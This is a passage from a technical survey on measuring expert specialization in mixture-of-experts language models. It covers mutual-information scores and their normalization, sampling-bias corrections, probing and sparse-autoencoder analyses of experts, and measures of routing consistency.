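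If four experts have loads of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% in every sequence, the mutual information between expert and domain is at most 0.015 bits. Loads of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, as in Router A, allow up to 0.64 bits. A soft sequence-level loss can therefore preserve domain patterns, as it did in the 155-billion-parameter model in *Let's Scale Step by Step*.

### Training on a single domain

A wide scope helps only if the text within it is varied. Hou and Yurtsever tested the effect of unvaried text by training the released OLMoE-1B-7B further on either a mixture of six domains or a new corpus from one domain. They compared no balancing, a load-balancing loss, expert-bias balancing with fixed steps, and their own variant, which changes each bias in proportion to the load error.

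Specialization was measured as the mutual information between experts and domain labels, averaged over the 16 layers. Each model was run on 256 held-out passages of 4,096 tokens from each of the seven domains. The original model had 0.141 nats, about 7% of the maximum of 1.95. The table gives the results after 16,500 steps. Maximum overload was measured on the kind of text on which the model had trained.

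| Balancing | Mixed text: maximum overload | Mixed text: mutual information | One domain: maximum overload | One domain: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 |
| Loss, coefficient 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 |
| Bias, fixed step | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 |
| Bias, proportional step | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 |

On mixed text, the bias methods evened out the loads with almost no loss of mutual information. On text from a single domain, they cut mutual information roughly in half. The model without balancing kept nearly all of its mutual information, so the change of text did not cause the drop. Each batch contained only one domain, so evening out the loads meant spreading that domain over all the experts. About half of the loss came from the new domain. The rest came from the six older domains, because the biases that spread the new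 text also made those domains' distributions over the experts more similar.

Hou and Yurtsever then set the biases to zero and measured the same models again. Mutual information rose to about 0.11 nats, recovering more than half of the drop, and perplexity fell by 0.9% on the new text and 2.6% on the old mixture. The router's weights therefore still contained most of the lost specialization, but the biases had masked it during expert selection. But loads became very uneven again, and the researchers do not recommend the change for regular use.

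The effects of the load-balancing loss can't be switched off in the same way, because they are in the weights. At a coefficient of 0.01, the loss preserved more mutual information than the biases did but balanced the loads far less. When Hou and Yurtsever raised the coefficient to 0.4, the loads were still less even than with either bias method, and the mutual information was lower. For a given degree of balance, the biases therefore reduced specialization less in this model. The evidence comes from one architecture and fairly short training runs.

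### Which entropy to divide by

Papers often divide mutual information by an entropy to get a score between 0 and 1, and the choice of entropy can change the ranking of models. The table shows three common versions of this score for the invented routers.

| Router | Mutual information, bits | Divided by H(expert) | Divided by the geometric mean of both entropies | Divided by H(label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
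| A | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Dividing by H(expert) makes Router C look almost as specialized as Router A. Router C's selections carry little information about the domain, but its load entropy is also small, so the ratio is high. If Router C sent 20% of the tokens from each of domains 2, 3 and 4 to that domain's own expert, instead of 12%, its ratio would be 0.36, higher than Router A's, even though its mutual information would be only 0.31 bits, less than half of Router A's.

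Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, object to any normalization that depends on the grouping under evaluation, because it can favor one grouping over another for reasons unrelated to the information they carry. They recommend dividing by the entropy of the reference labels, H(label). *NMINE* (2026) uses this version because H(label) is the same for every model on the same labeled text, so dividing by it preserves the models' ranking by mutual information. The score is then the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that is removed by knowing the selected expert. This differs from the accuracy of guessing the label from the expert, which is 70% for Router A.

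Some researchers divide mutual information by the smaller of H(expert) and H(label). *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) does so, and warns that the score can approach 1 when one expert handles almost everything and the others have tiny niches. For example, if one domain makes up 1% of tokens and four others share the rest equally, a router that gives the rare domain its own expert and sends everything else to one other expert scores 1. Dividing by H(label) instead gives 0.04. The paper's remedy is to report load entropy next to the score.

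Even after dividing by H(label), the highest possible score can differ between models. It is below 1 when log₂(E/k) is below H(label). Mixtral's maximum on seven domains, for example, is 0.71. An analyst comparing models with different ratios of E to k should therefore report the maximum along with the score.

### Bias from limited samples

Mutual information calculated from a finite sample is too high on average. Even if the router ignores the labels, chance makes the columns of the table slightly different, and any difference counts as information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the effect from the entropies. An entropy estimated from N independent samples over c possible outcomes is too low by about (c − 1)/2N nats. Mutual information is H(expert) + H(label) minus the entropy of the E × M cells, where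 M is the number of labels. The shortfall is largest for the cells, and the three errors combine to

bias ≈ (E − 1)(M − 1) / 2N nats

With 64 experts, seven domains and 100,000 independent tokens, this bias is 0.002 nats, which is negligible. With 1,000 labels it is 0.31 nats, more than twice the mutual information that Hou and Yurtsever found between OLMoE's experts and real domains. Switching from broad domains to fine categories could therefore raise the estimated mutual information even if routing had nothing to do with the new labels.

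Subtracting the formula's value works if the table is well filled. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tests this correction on other neural networks. With ample samples, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In sparsely filled tables, it grew to several bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

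The formula also assumes independent samples, but tokens from one document are not independent. They share a subject and a vocabulary, so the router tends to route them similarly. If a sample of legal text consists of five judgments from one court, an expert that responds to that court's stock phrases will seem to specialize in law, even if the judgments contain many thousands of tokens.

A permutation test can account for the dependence between tokens in the same document by shuffling labels between whole documents. The analyst keeps each document's expert selections together, reassigns the labels at random, recalculates mutual information, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of shuffles that reach or exceed the observed value gives a p-value, and the average across shuffles estimates how much mutual information arises by chance. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would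 ignore the dependence within documents and underestimate the chance level.

Hou and Yurtsever's sample had 7.3 million tokens, for which the formula gives a bias of about 0.00003 nats even if each token counts as only one sample. When they shuffled labels between passages, the mutual information was 0.0007 nats, more than 20 times as much. The formula gives that much bias for about 270,000 independent tokens. This chance level was still far below the 0.141 nats they measured, but it might not have been with fewer documents or more labels.

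Another possible correction is to subtract the average of the shuffles. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* reports that in simulations this removed much of the bias but tended to overcorrect, because the upward bias is larger when there is little true information, as in shuffled data.

Adjusted mutual information combines the correction for chance with a normalization:

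adjusted I = (I − I_chance) / (I_max − I_chance)

Adjusted mutual information, (I − I_chance)/(I_max − I_chance), is 0 when the measured value I equals the chance level and 1 when it equals the maximum. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) credits it to Vinh and colleagues, who calculate I_chance over random tables with the same row and column totals. Suppose each token selects eight of a layer's 64 experts, and the layer's mutual information with 1,000 labels is 0.40 nats, with a chance level of 0.31. The maximum is log(64/8), or 2.08 nats, so the plain ratio I/I_max is 0.19 and the adjusted value is 0.05. The random tables treat every token as independent, so for text it is safer to estimate I_chance by shuffling whole documents.

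### Counts and gate scores

An analyst can fill the table with gate scores instead of counts, which can change the result considerably. Each token adds its score for an expert to the corresponding cell, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Suppose code and prose tokens are equally common, and a top-2 layer selects experts 1 and 2 for every token, with gate scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for code and 0.1 and 0.9 for prose. The counts are identical for code and prose, so they give zero mutual information between experts and labels, while the gate scores give 0.53 bits.

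Mutual information also has a higher limit when it is computed from router weights instead of selection counts. A router can put nearly all of a token's weight on one of its k experts, so if the total weight is spread evenly across experts, the limit rises from log₂(E/k) to log₂ E. In OLMoE-1B-7B, that is 6 bits instead of 3. Some analysts use the router's scores for all E experts before top-k selection, which can register differences among experts that never ran. All score-based versions also depend on the gating function, as gate entropy does, and ignore the biases that help decide which experts are selected in models with expert-bias balancing. Counts are therefore better for comparing balancing regimes, though scores can also show how strongly a router favors the experts it selects.

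### A bilingual test with grammatical labels

Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, used scores from before the top-k selection to study labels that vary within a text. They trained an English–German model with 86.4 million parameters, using a load-balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.01. Four of the model's eight layers have eight experts each, three of which are selected per token.

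The labels come from a theory of language that separates memorized words from rules. "Lexical" tokens are mainly irregular forms, such as "became". "Grammatical" tokens are regular past tenses and auxiliaries that agree with their subject. "Syntactic" tokens are subordinating conjunctions and words that head certain clauses. The test set has 12,000 sentences, 2,000 for each category in each language, with one labeled token per sentence. A language model generated the sentences and a parser checked them.

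One version of the model was trained only on English for eight epochs and then on a growing share of German. A baseline was trained on a fixed mixture of 80% English and 20% German. The table gives mutual information in nats, where the maximum for three equally common categories is 1.10.

| Layer | English first | Mixed from the start | Average after shuffling (English first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
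| 3 | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.260 | 0.0003 |
| 7 | 0.021 | 0.074 | 0.0001 |

In every layer, the observed mutual information was higher than in any of 1,000 shuffles of the sentence labels. Routing and category are clearly associated, but even in layer 5 the association accounts for only about 10% of the uncertainty in the English-first model and 24% in the baseline.

Gopinath and colleagues also tested how much of this association the router had to learn. In layer 5, the mutual information was 0.002 for a router with random assignments and 0.027 for a router whose weights stayed at their initial values while the rest of the model trained. The second figure is about a quarter of the trained router's value. So some of the association arises because tokens in the same category have similar vectors, which even an untrained router tends to send to the same experts.

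Halving the load-balancing coefficient to 0.005 raised the value in layer 5 from 0.115 to 0.148 and made the loads less even. This fits the view that weaker balancing permits more specialization, but the evidence is weak because changing the random seed had nearly as large an effect, giving 0.089 instead of 0.115 for the same English-first setup. Gopinath and colleagues describe the balancing loss as a push toward using the experts alike for all categories. Router B's example with word classes shows that the loss need not have this effect. Gopinath and colleagues mixed their categories within the training data, so loads could be even while each category had its own experts.

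Results differed most between seeds when the researchers measured each language separately. In layer 5 of the baseline, mutual information was 0.646 for English and 0.112 for German with one seed, but 0.078 for English and 0.213 for German with the other. The English-first model had a smaller gap between the languages with both seeds, which suggests that the training order made specialization more even across languages, though this is based on only two seeds.

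Pooling the languages also hid part of the association between experts and categories. For one baseline seed, the mutual information was 0.260 when the languages were pooled and 0.379 when it was computed for each language and averaged. An expert can process one category in English and another in German, and these patterns partly cancel in a combined table.

The router may be responding to particular words rather than to the categories. One set of 3,000 English examples of subordinating conjunctions contains only 21 distinct words, so an expert that recognized "because" and "although" would appear to recognize syntax. Shuffling labels between sentences cannot rule this out, since sentences with the same labeled word are not independent evidence about the category. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate category from word identity and frequency.

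### Mutual information as a training objective

Some developers train models to increase mutual information directly. *Adaptive Conditional Expert Selection Network for Multi-domain Recommendation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds the negative mutual information between experts and domains to the loss of an advertising model for 33 domains. *Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (2025) does the same with patient groups in a model that diagnoses skin diseases. Mutual information is a safer objective than the divergence from uniform, because it is zero when all inputs go to the same experts.

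*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses no labels. Its training penalty favors concentrated gate scores. If loads are even, this raises a form of mutual information between expert and input. The router then assigns inputs to experts more sharply, but as with Router B, this does not ensure that the experts correspond to any human-defined category.

When a model is trained to increase mutual information, a high value mainly shows that training achieved its objective. It is not independent evidence that specialization is useful or that it arose from learning the task. That evidence has to come from other outcomes. When Dong and colleagues removed the mutual-information component, the share of cases in which the top-ranked ad appeared among the model's ten best candidates fell from 60.6% to 60.3%, and a ranking score on a public dataset fell from 0.6257 to 0.6253.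 Tying experts to domains seems to have helped only slightly.

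## Finer labels: words, tasks and learned features

Every metric so far compares routing with labels that an analyst chose, and different labels can change the result for the same router. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a model that processes drawings. With five experts, one mainly received faces and cats, another snowflakes and a third pencil-like objects. Some of the cats sent to the first expert looked like faces. That expert would have low purity against the drawings' class labels, although a person who saw its drawings could recognize what they have in common.

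Researchers disagree about whether experts in language models specialize in domains, words, narrow tasks or mixtures of unrelated features, partly because they have used different labels and studied different models.

### Topic scores and vocabulary

Subjects differ in vocabulary, so a router that responds only to individual words will still send different subjects to different experts. Suppose legal and medical text are equally common. In both, a quarter of the tokens are "the" and a quarter are "of". The other half are "court" in the legal text and "patient" in the medical text. A top-1 router sends "court" and "the" to expert 1, and "patient" and "of" to expert 2. Loads are even, purity is 0.75, and the mutual information between expert and domain is 0.19 bits. The router uses only the word, but an analyst might conclude from these figures that expert 1 specializes in law.

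The hash-routed first layers of DeepSeek-V4 work this way, so any association with domain in those layers comes from vocabulary alone.

One control is to calculate mutual information with the token held fixed:

I(expert; domain | token) = H(expert | token) − H(expert | token, domain)

This is the information that the domain adds once the token is known, and it is zero in the example. It can also be higher than the ordinary mutual information. If "cell" goes to expert 1 in biology and expert 2 in law, while "tissue" does the reverse, the two domains may use both experts equally overall, even though the router sends each word to a different expert depending on the domain. The calculation needs a lot of text because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and the upward bias in estimates of mutual information grows with the number of labels.

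*RouterInterp* measured how well the word alone predicts routing. The researchers counted which experts usually received each token and used these counts to predict routing on new text. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). A predictor that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of true cases. Both models in the table send an average expert 12.5% of tokens, so this baseline is about 0.22. The last two rows of the table come from classifiers trained on a few components of the token's vector. Sparse-autoencoder features are components learned by a separate network, and each tends to respond to one interpretable pattern.

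| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Largest coordinates of the token's vector | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

The OLMoE result is good evidence that experts specialize in words. A table of tokens predicts much of that layer's routing. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, such a table does little better than the baseline, though words matter more in the early layers. In layer 4, two tokens of context gave an F1 of 0.535, close to the 0.569 from learned features.

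### Comparisons within the same word

A stricter test compares occurrences of one word in different contexts. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues isolated meaning from the word itself by comparing routing for pairs of sentences that used the same word in the same sense or in different senses. In a second experiment, they isolated the word from its surroundings by keeping the context fixed and replacing the word with one of similar or dissimilar meaning.

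For each of nine text domains, Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. As a related control, they selected each set twice, using separate documents, to check that it reflected the domain and not the particular documents. The two sets for the same domain shared 58–74% of their neurons, depending on the model, while sets for different domains shared 15–24% and random sets would share about 6%.

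They then repeated the comparison using only tokens that occur in every group of text. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens qualified, but they made up 9–16% of all text. In OLMoE, the overlap between domains doubled from 24% to 48%, so shared vocabulary explains part of what domains have in common. The overlap within a domain rose less, from 74% to 86%, and the gap between the two fell from 51 to 37 percentage points. In the other models, the gap shrank by a smaller proportion.

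This is strong evidence for domain specialization, because the same few words activate different neurons in different subjects. However, the control is incomplete because it fixes which tokens are compared but not their proportions, so a domain could still differ from the others because it uses one of these tokens more often. Using different neurons also doesn't necessarily mean using different experts, since two domains can use different neurons within the same expert.

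A domain label can hide differences in text format. Zhou and colleagues had both multiple-choice questions and longer passages for four of their subjects. Within a subject, neuron sets from the two formats shared 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for separate samples in the same format. An apparent difference in how a model processes medicine and mathematics may therefore come partly from the format of the text.

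### Probes and the search for the best expert

*The Expert Strikes Back* used probes to look for concepts inside experts. Probes are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. If a probe that uses one neuron works as well as one that uses 64, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept. The study compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which have a single feed-forward network per layer. It covered 58 concepts: 16 word classes, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and 10 surface properties, such as consisting only of digits.

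For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. To probe an expert, they kept only the tokens the router sent to it. They selected the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, trained the probe on 75% of the tokens and scored it on the rest. They repeated this for every expert in every layer and reported the best result for each concept.

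With a single neuron, the best experts often had nearly perfect F1 scores, while the dense models scored much lower. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters per token. Models that select a smaller fraction of their experts also scored higher. The researchers conclude that sparse routing leads neurons, and to some extent whole experts, to represent single concepts.

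But reporting only the best result favors models with many experts. OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts to search, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward networks. Suppose that every probe has a true score of 0.80 and that chance in the test tokens typically shifts each measured score by about 0.03. The best of 32 probes would score about 0.86, and the best of 1,024 about 0.90. The paper describes only one split of the tokens, so the researchers seem to have chosen the best expert using the same tokens that they used for its final score.

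The trend across mixture-of-experts models has the same weakness. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has sparser routing, has 6,144 experts in total and Mixtral has 256, so there are 24 times as many experts in which to find a good one. Some of the advantage may be real, since a model with more experts could well contain one that represents a given concept cleanly, but that would not mean that its typical expert does.

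Keeping only the tokens an expert receives can also unbalance the sample. If the router sends the expert mostly adjectives, so that they make up 90% of the remaining tokens, a probe for adjectives that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95. Unless the sample is rebalanced after filtering, a high score may reflect the router's selectivity more than anything in the neurons.

Two models with the same architecture but different load-balancing rules have the same number of experts to search, so this advantage would largely cancel out. Uneven loads would still matter, because rarely used experts have few test tokens and can more easily score well by luck. It would be safer to choose the expert on one set of tokens, score it on another, and report the median expert's score alongside the best one's.

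### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts are neither domain specialists nor processors of particular words, but perform narrow tasks. To measure this without human categories, the researchers grouped the model's vocabulary into K clusters according to the vectors the model uses to predict tokens. For each expert, P is the distribution of its tokens over the clusters, and Q is the average of these distributions over all experts in the layer. The specialization score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

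S = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier for routing entropy. S is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. To correct for small samples, the researchers subtract the score an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random.

That correction doesn't remove the effect of uneven loads. With domains in place of clusters, and no sampling noise, the average score is 0.15 for Router A, 0 for Router B and 0.38 for Router C. Router C, which has nearly collapsed, scores highest because both Q and the average over experts give each of its three rarely used experts as much weight as the busy one. If Q counts every token once and the average is weighted by load, Router C's score falls to 0.05 and Router A's stays at 0.15. The weighted version is therefore better for comparing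 balancing regimes.

The researchers calculated the score both for the tokens an expert receives and for those its output makes more likely. To calculate the second score, they projected the expert's output directly onto the vocabulary, a technique called the logit lens. In OLMoE's last layers, these output scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers take this as evidence that the experts perform fine-grained tasks, since a domain specialist should already score highly with broad clusters.

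However, dividing categories more finely can never lower a Jensen–Shannon divergence. The clusters for different values of K are not exact subdivisions of one another, but scores should still usually rise with K, regardless of how tokens are routed to experts. A fairer test would compare each score with the score for random groups of tokens of the same sizes. If the ten broad clusters scored no higher than ten random groups, that would be evidence against domain specialization.

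Comparing received and promoted tokens at the same K is more informative. With 5,000 clusters, the expert in OLMoE's last layer that closes LaTeX brackets scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for those it promoted. This expert is the clearest evidence for the task account.

The researchers also tested whether experts do what their labels describe. They took 30 experts in OLMoE, wrote 20 prompts to match each label, and ranked the layer's experts by how much they directly raised the score of an expected word. The labeled expert was usually first or among the top eight. Because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, a place in the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert. A more useful result is that the router did not select the labeled expert in 80% of cases when the prompts were written for other experts.

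### Mixtures of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* uses sparse-autoencoder features to compare two hypotheses. If experts specialize in domains, the features that lead the router to an expert should belong to one subject. If specialization is "superposed" (the paper's term), an expert handles a set of largely unrelated features.

To find the features behind an expert's selection, the researchers used the expert's margin, the difference between its raw score and the score it must exceed to be among the top k. They estimated how much the margin would change if a feature were removed, and looked for features that raised the margin mainly on tokens the expert received. They assigned each feature to at most one expert. A language model described the features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 most important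 features fell into.

An expert's features fell in an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If 20 features were placed at random in 50 equally large clusters, they would fall in an expected 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, of them. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than a random selection, but they usually cover many subjects. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as bruises, to code and scientific notation, to the last parts of brand names and to electronic components.

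A count of 1 is a very strict standard for a domain specialist, because 50 clusters might divide a broad subject such as medicine into diseases, drugs and anatomy. The count also ignores how evenly an expert's features are spread across clusters. If ten features were in one medical cluster and the other ten were each in a different cluster, the expert would occupy 11 clusters, the same as the average, even though half of its features shared a subject. The chance level is also uncertain, because unequal cluster sizes would lower it and bring it closer to the measured counts.

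*RouterInterp* gives two reasons why experts might combine unrelated features. The first is that features that often occur together can interfere with each other if they share an expert, whereas unrelated ones, such as words for injuries and electronic components, rarely appear in the same passage. The second is that load balancing over a narrow scope spreads each subject's tokens across all the experts, so every expert handles part of every subject.

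The second argument is consistent with the effects of narrow scope on domain frequency and mutual information, but the researchers did not test it by varying the balancing. They studied two released models that differ in many ways besides balancing. A direct test would count clusters in pairs of models that differ only in balancing scope, like those Qiu and colleagues trained. If the argument is right, the count should fall as the scope widens.

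Balancing over a wide scope could not remove the mixtures entirely. An evenly loaded expert receives far more tokens than a narrow concept such as injuries can supply, so it has to take on many concepts. A wider scope can only affect how closely related those concepts are. In toy models with ten experts, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts giving more features their own clean representation were generally used less on arbitrary inputs, but much more when those features were present. Requiring equal loads works against this pattern of use.

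The evidence from domain labels is also limited. *RouterInterp* found lift near 1, but it covered only three layers of gpt-oss-20b and about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile. A few experts had high lift for sources such as GitHub or arXiv, but lift was at or below 1 for most expert-subset pairs. Narrow balancing alone could keep lift close to 1, and OpenAI has not reported the model's batch size.

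### Why the explanation scores can't be compared

*The Expert Strikes Back* and *RouterInterp* both used language models to describe each expert and to predict from the description when the expert would be active. The first reports F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. *RouterInterp* reports averages of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B, but these lower figures do not necessarily mean that its descriptions are worse.

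However, half of the examples in the first study were positive, compared with 15% in the second. The table shows how this affects two predictors.

| Predictor | F1 with 50% positives | F1 with 15% positives |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The second predictor is equally good in both columns. Its F1 falls only because there are more negatives to accept by mistake.

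Converting the scores to a common share of positives wouldn't make them comparable either. *The Expert Strikes Back* took its positive examples from the 40 snippets in which an expert's output was largest, while *RouterInterp* used any text containing a token routed to the expert. *RouterInterp* also told its scoring model to reject matches based only on a shared word or topic.

*RouterInterp* evaluated the other method with its own test. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where a simple list of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.34. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. So a description based on an expert's largest outputs can fit those cases well and still miss most of the tokens the expert normally processes.

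In *The Expert Strikes Back*, a language model described one OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets shown to the model contained "i.e." But the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "jungle".

*RouterInterp*'s descriptions have the opposite weakness. They draw on up to 45 features and may list several unrelated contexts joined by "or", which can predict routing well without identifying anything the contexts share. Going from 25 to 45 features made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only about 0.03.

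### Features in the output of an expert

An expert can receive many kinds of tokens and still contribute mainly to one subject. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the output of a mixture-of-experts layer instead of its input. The activation of an active feature i is a linear function of that output, so it divides exactly into one part per expert and a constant:

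fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here gⱼ is the gate score of expert j, uⱼ is its output, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the autoencoder's weights and offset for the feature. Zhuo and colleagues kept the positive parts, calculated each expert's share and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if its share of that feature was at least 20%.

In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 57–62% of the roughly one million features had one dominant expert, and 85–93% had one or two. Gate scores alone do not explain this concentration. In layer 30, the highest gate score averaged 0.23, but the expert contributing most to a feature supplied an average of 51% of the total positive contribution.

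The dominated features often had a clear theme. For one expert in layer 30, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the other experts. Another expert concentrated on web pages (78.6% against 3.5%) and a third on geometry (78.1% against 2.0%). When a language model grouped the layer's 128 experts by their labels, it put 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Another 21 dealt with the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure, and would not obviously fit in a list of topics.

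These results favor domain specialization at a finer level than "code" or "mathematics". They seem to contradict *RouterInterp*, but the two studies measured different things in different models. *RouterInterp* identified input features that lead the router to select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues identified output features that an expert helps to produce. The expert for Java could receive many unrelated tokens and contribute little to most of them.

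The percentages also count every feature equally, whether it is active in most sentences or once in a million tokens. If 86.7% of an expert's features concern Java, Java does not necessarily make up 86.7% of its work. Some experts in the same layer also mix topics, including one that covers both programming algorithms and physical exercise.

That expert also shows the limits of word labels. A list of the tokens it received was mostly function words such as "the" and "of", and the programming theme was barely visible even after Zhuo and colleagues adjusted for common words. One of its features is active only on the symbol "<=" in the loop of a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. Nothing about the symbol itself indicates a search, so the label must include the context to show the theme.

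### Several domains within one expert

Domain specialization and mixed experts are compatible if different domains use different neurons in the same expert. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking how much of the difference between domains could come from routing alone. In that case, each expert would rank its neurons in the same order for every domain, and domains would differ only in how many of the selected neurons each expert supplied. For domains d and c, with n selected neurons in each set, the overlap would then be

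Σₑ min(nₑ(d), nₑ(c)) / n

where nₑ is the number supplied by expert e. This is also the highest overlap those numbers allow. In OLMoE, it was 40%, but the actual overlap was only 24%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 49% and 15%. Domains therefore use partly different neurons even in the experts they share.

An expert that handles both law and medicine can thus have separate neurons for each, which its domain table would not show. So even if an expert trained under narrow balancing is used about equally often in every domain, its neurons may still specialize by domain. Zhou and colleagues did not compare balancing rules, so it remains unknown whether narrow balancing causes domains to be separated by neurons within experts instead of by the choice of expert.

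Wang, Xu and colleagues also study shared experts in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They looked at groups of experts instead of single ones and found a "standing committee" that stays the same across domains in three models. This is evidence against the view that a model sends each subject to a separate set of experts. But experts outside the committee could still specialize, and those in it may process different subjects with different neurons. Other researchers doubt that any human category is fundamental and argue that routing follows the geometry of the token vectors.

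### Changes during training

How specialized experts appear also depends on when an analyst measures them. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse-autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialize by meaning. The index did not rise or fall steadily during training, and it did not keep increasing as models improved. The researchers suggest that specialization has an optimal level.

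A higher index therefore does not always mean a better model. If the index follows this course at different speeds under two balancing regimes, the regime with the higher index halfway through training could have the lower one at the end. Comparing several checkpoints would show whether the difference lasts.

Experts can also keep changing while routing looks settled. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons and whole experts by importance at successive checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining. Between neighboring checkpoints, the median rank correlation was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons. These small changes accumulated, and the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. Neurons kept changing rank even between checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load moved to other experts.

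## Routing consistency across contexts

Researchers use the term "routing consistency" for at least four tests. Each compares the experts selected in two situations, but the meaning of a high score depends on the test. The table shows the expected results for an expert that responds to words and for one that responds to concepts.

| What stays the same | What changes | Word-driven expert | Concept-driven expert |
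|---|---|---|---|
| The word | Its context | High consistency in every context | High if the meaning stays the same, low if it changes |
| The concept | The word | Consistency near chance | High consistency |
| The input | The training checkpoint | High once routing has settled | High once routing has settled |
| The input | The model | High if both models divide the vocabulary alike | High if both models separate the same concepts |

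High routing consistency for one word can be evidence that experts don't align with concepts. If "bank" selects the same experts beside a river and in a financial report, routing doesn't reflect the difference in meaning. Words with only one meaning can't be used to distinguish experts that follow concepts from experts that follow words, because either kind would produce high consistency. The checkpoint and model tests also provide little evidence for or against concept alignment. In the hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4, for example, every word keeps the same experts throughout training.

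*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* uses the term in a fifth sense, to mean the share of a token's experts that carry over from one layer to the next after renumbering. This share was about 79% when neighboring layers shared a router and 48% when they didn't, a difference that mostly reflects the sharing.

### Shared experts and the chance level

Suppose two tokens select the sets of experts A and B, each of size k. Two measures of their overlap are common:

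shared-expert fraction = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sets of k experts share s experts, the shared fraction is s/k and the Jaccard overlap is s/(2k − s). For two sets of eight experts that share four, the shared fraction is 0.50 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.33.

Ternovtsii and Bilak gave their small model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". They found a Jaccard overlap of 14.3% in the first of three routing steps and described the experts as 86% different. Because the model selects four experts per step, a 14.3% overlap means that the two phrases shared one expert of the four, or 25%. With 1,024 equally loaded experts, the shared fraction expected by chance is 0.4%. The word therefore still influenced routing considerably, though this is a single pair of phrases.

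A weighted version of Jaccard overlap compares gate scores expert by expert, dividing the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) reports using both the weighted and unweighted versions to choose among several answers to the same problem. The two versions led to different choices in only 5.4% of 15,188 cases. As with mutual information, the unweighted version is safer for comparing load-balancing rules.

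Some overlap arises by chance. Let pₑ be the probability that a token selects expert e, so that the probabilities add up to k. Two unrelated tokens both select expert e with probability pₑ², and adding this up over all experts gives

expected number of shared experts = Σₑ pₑ²

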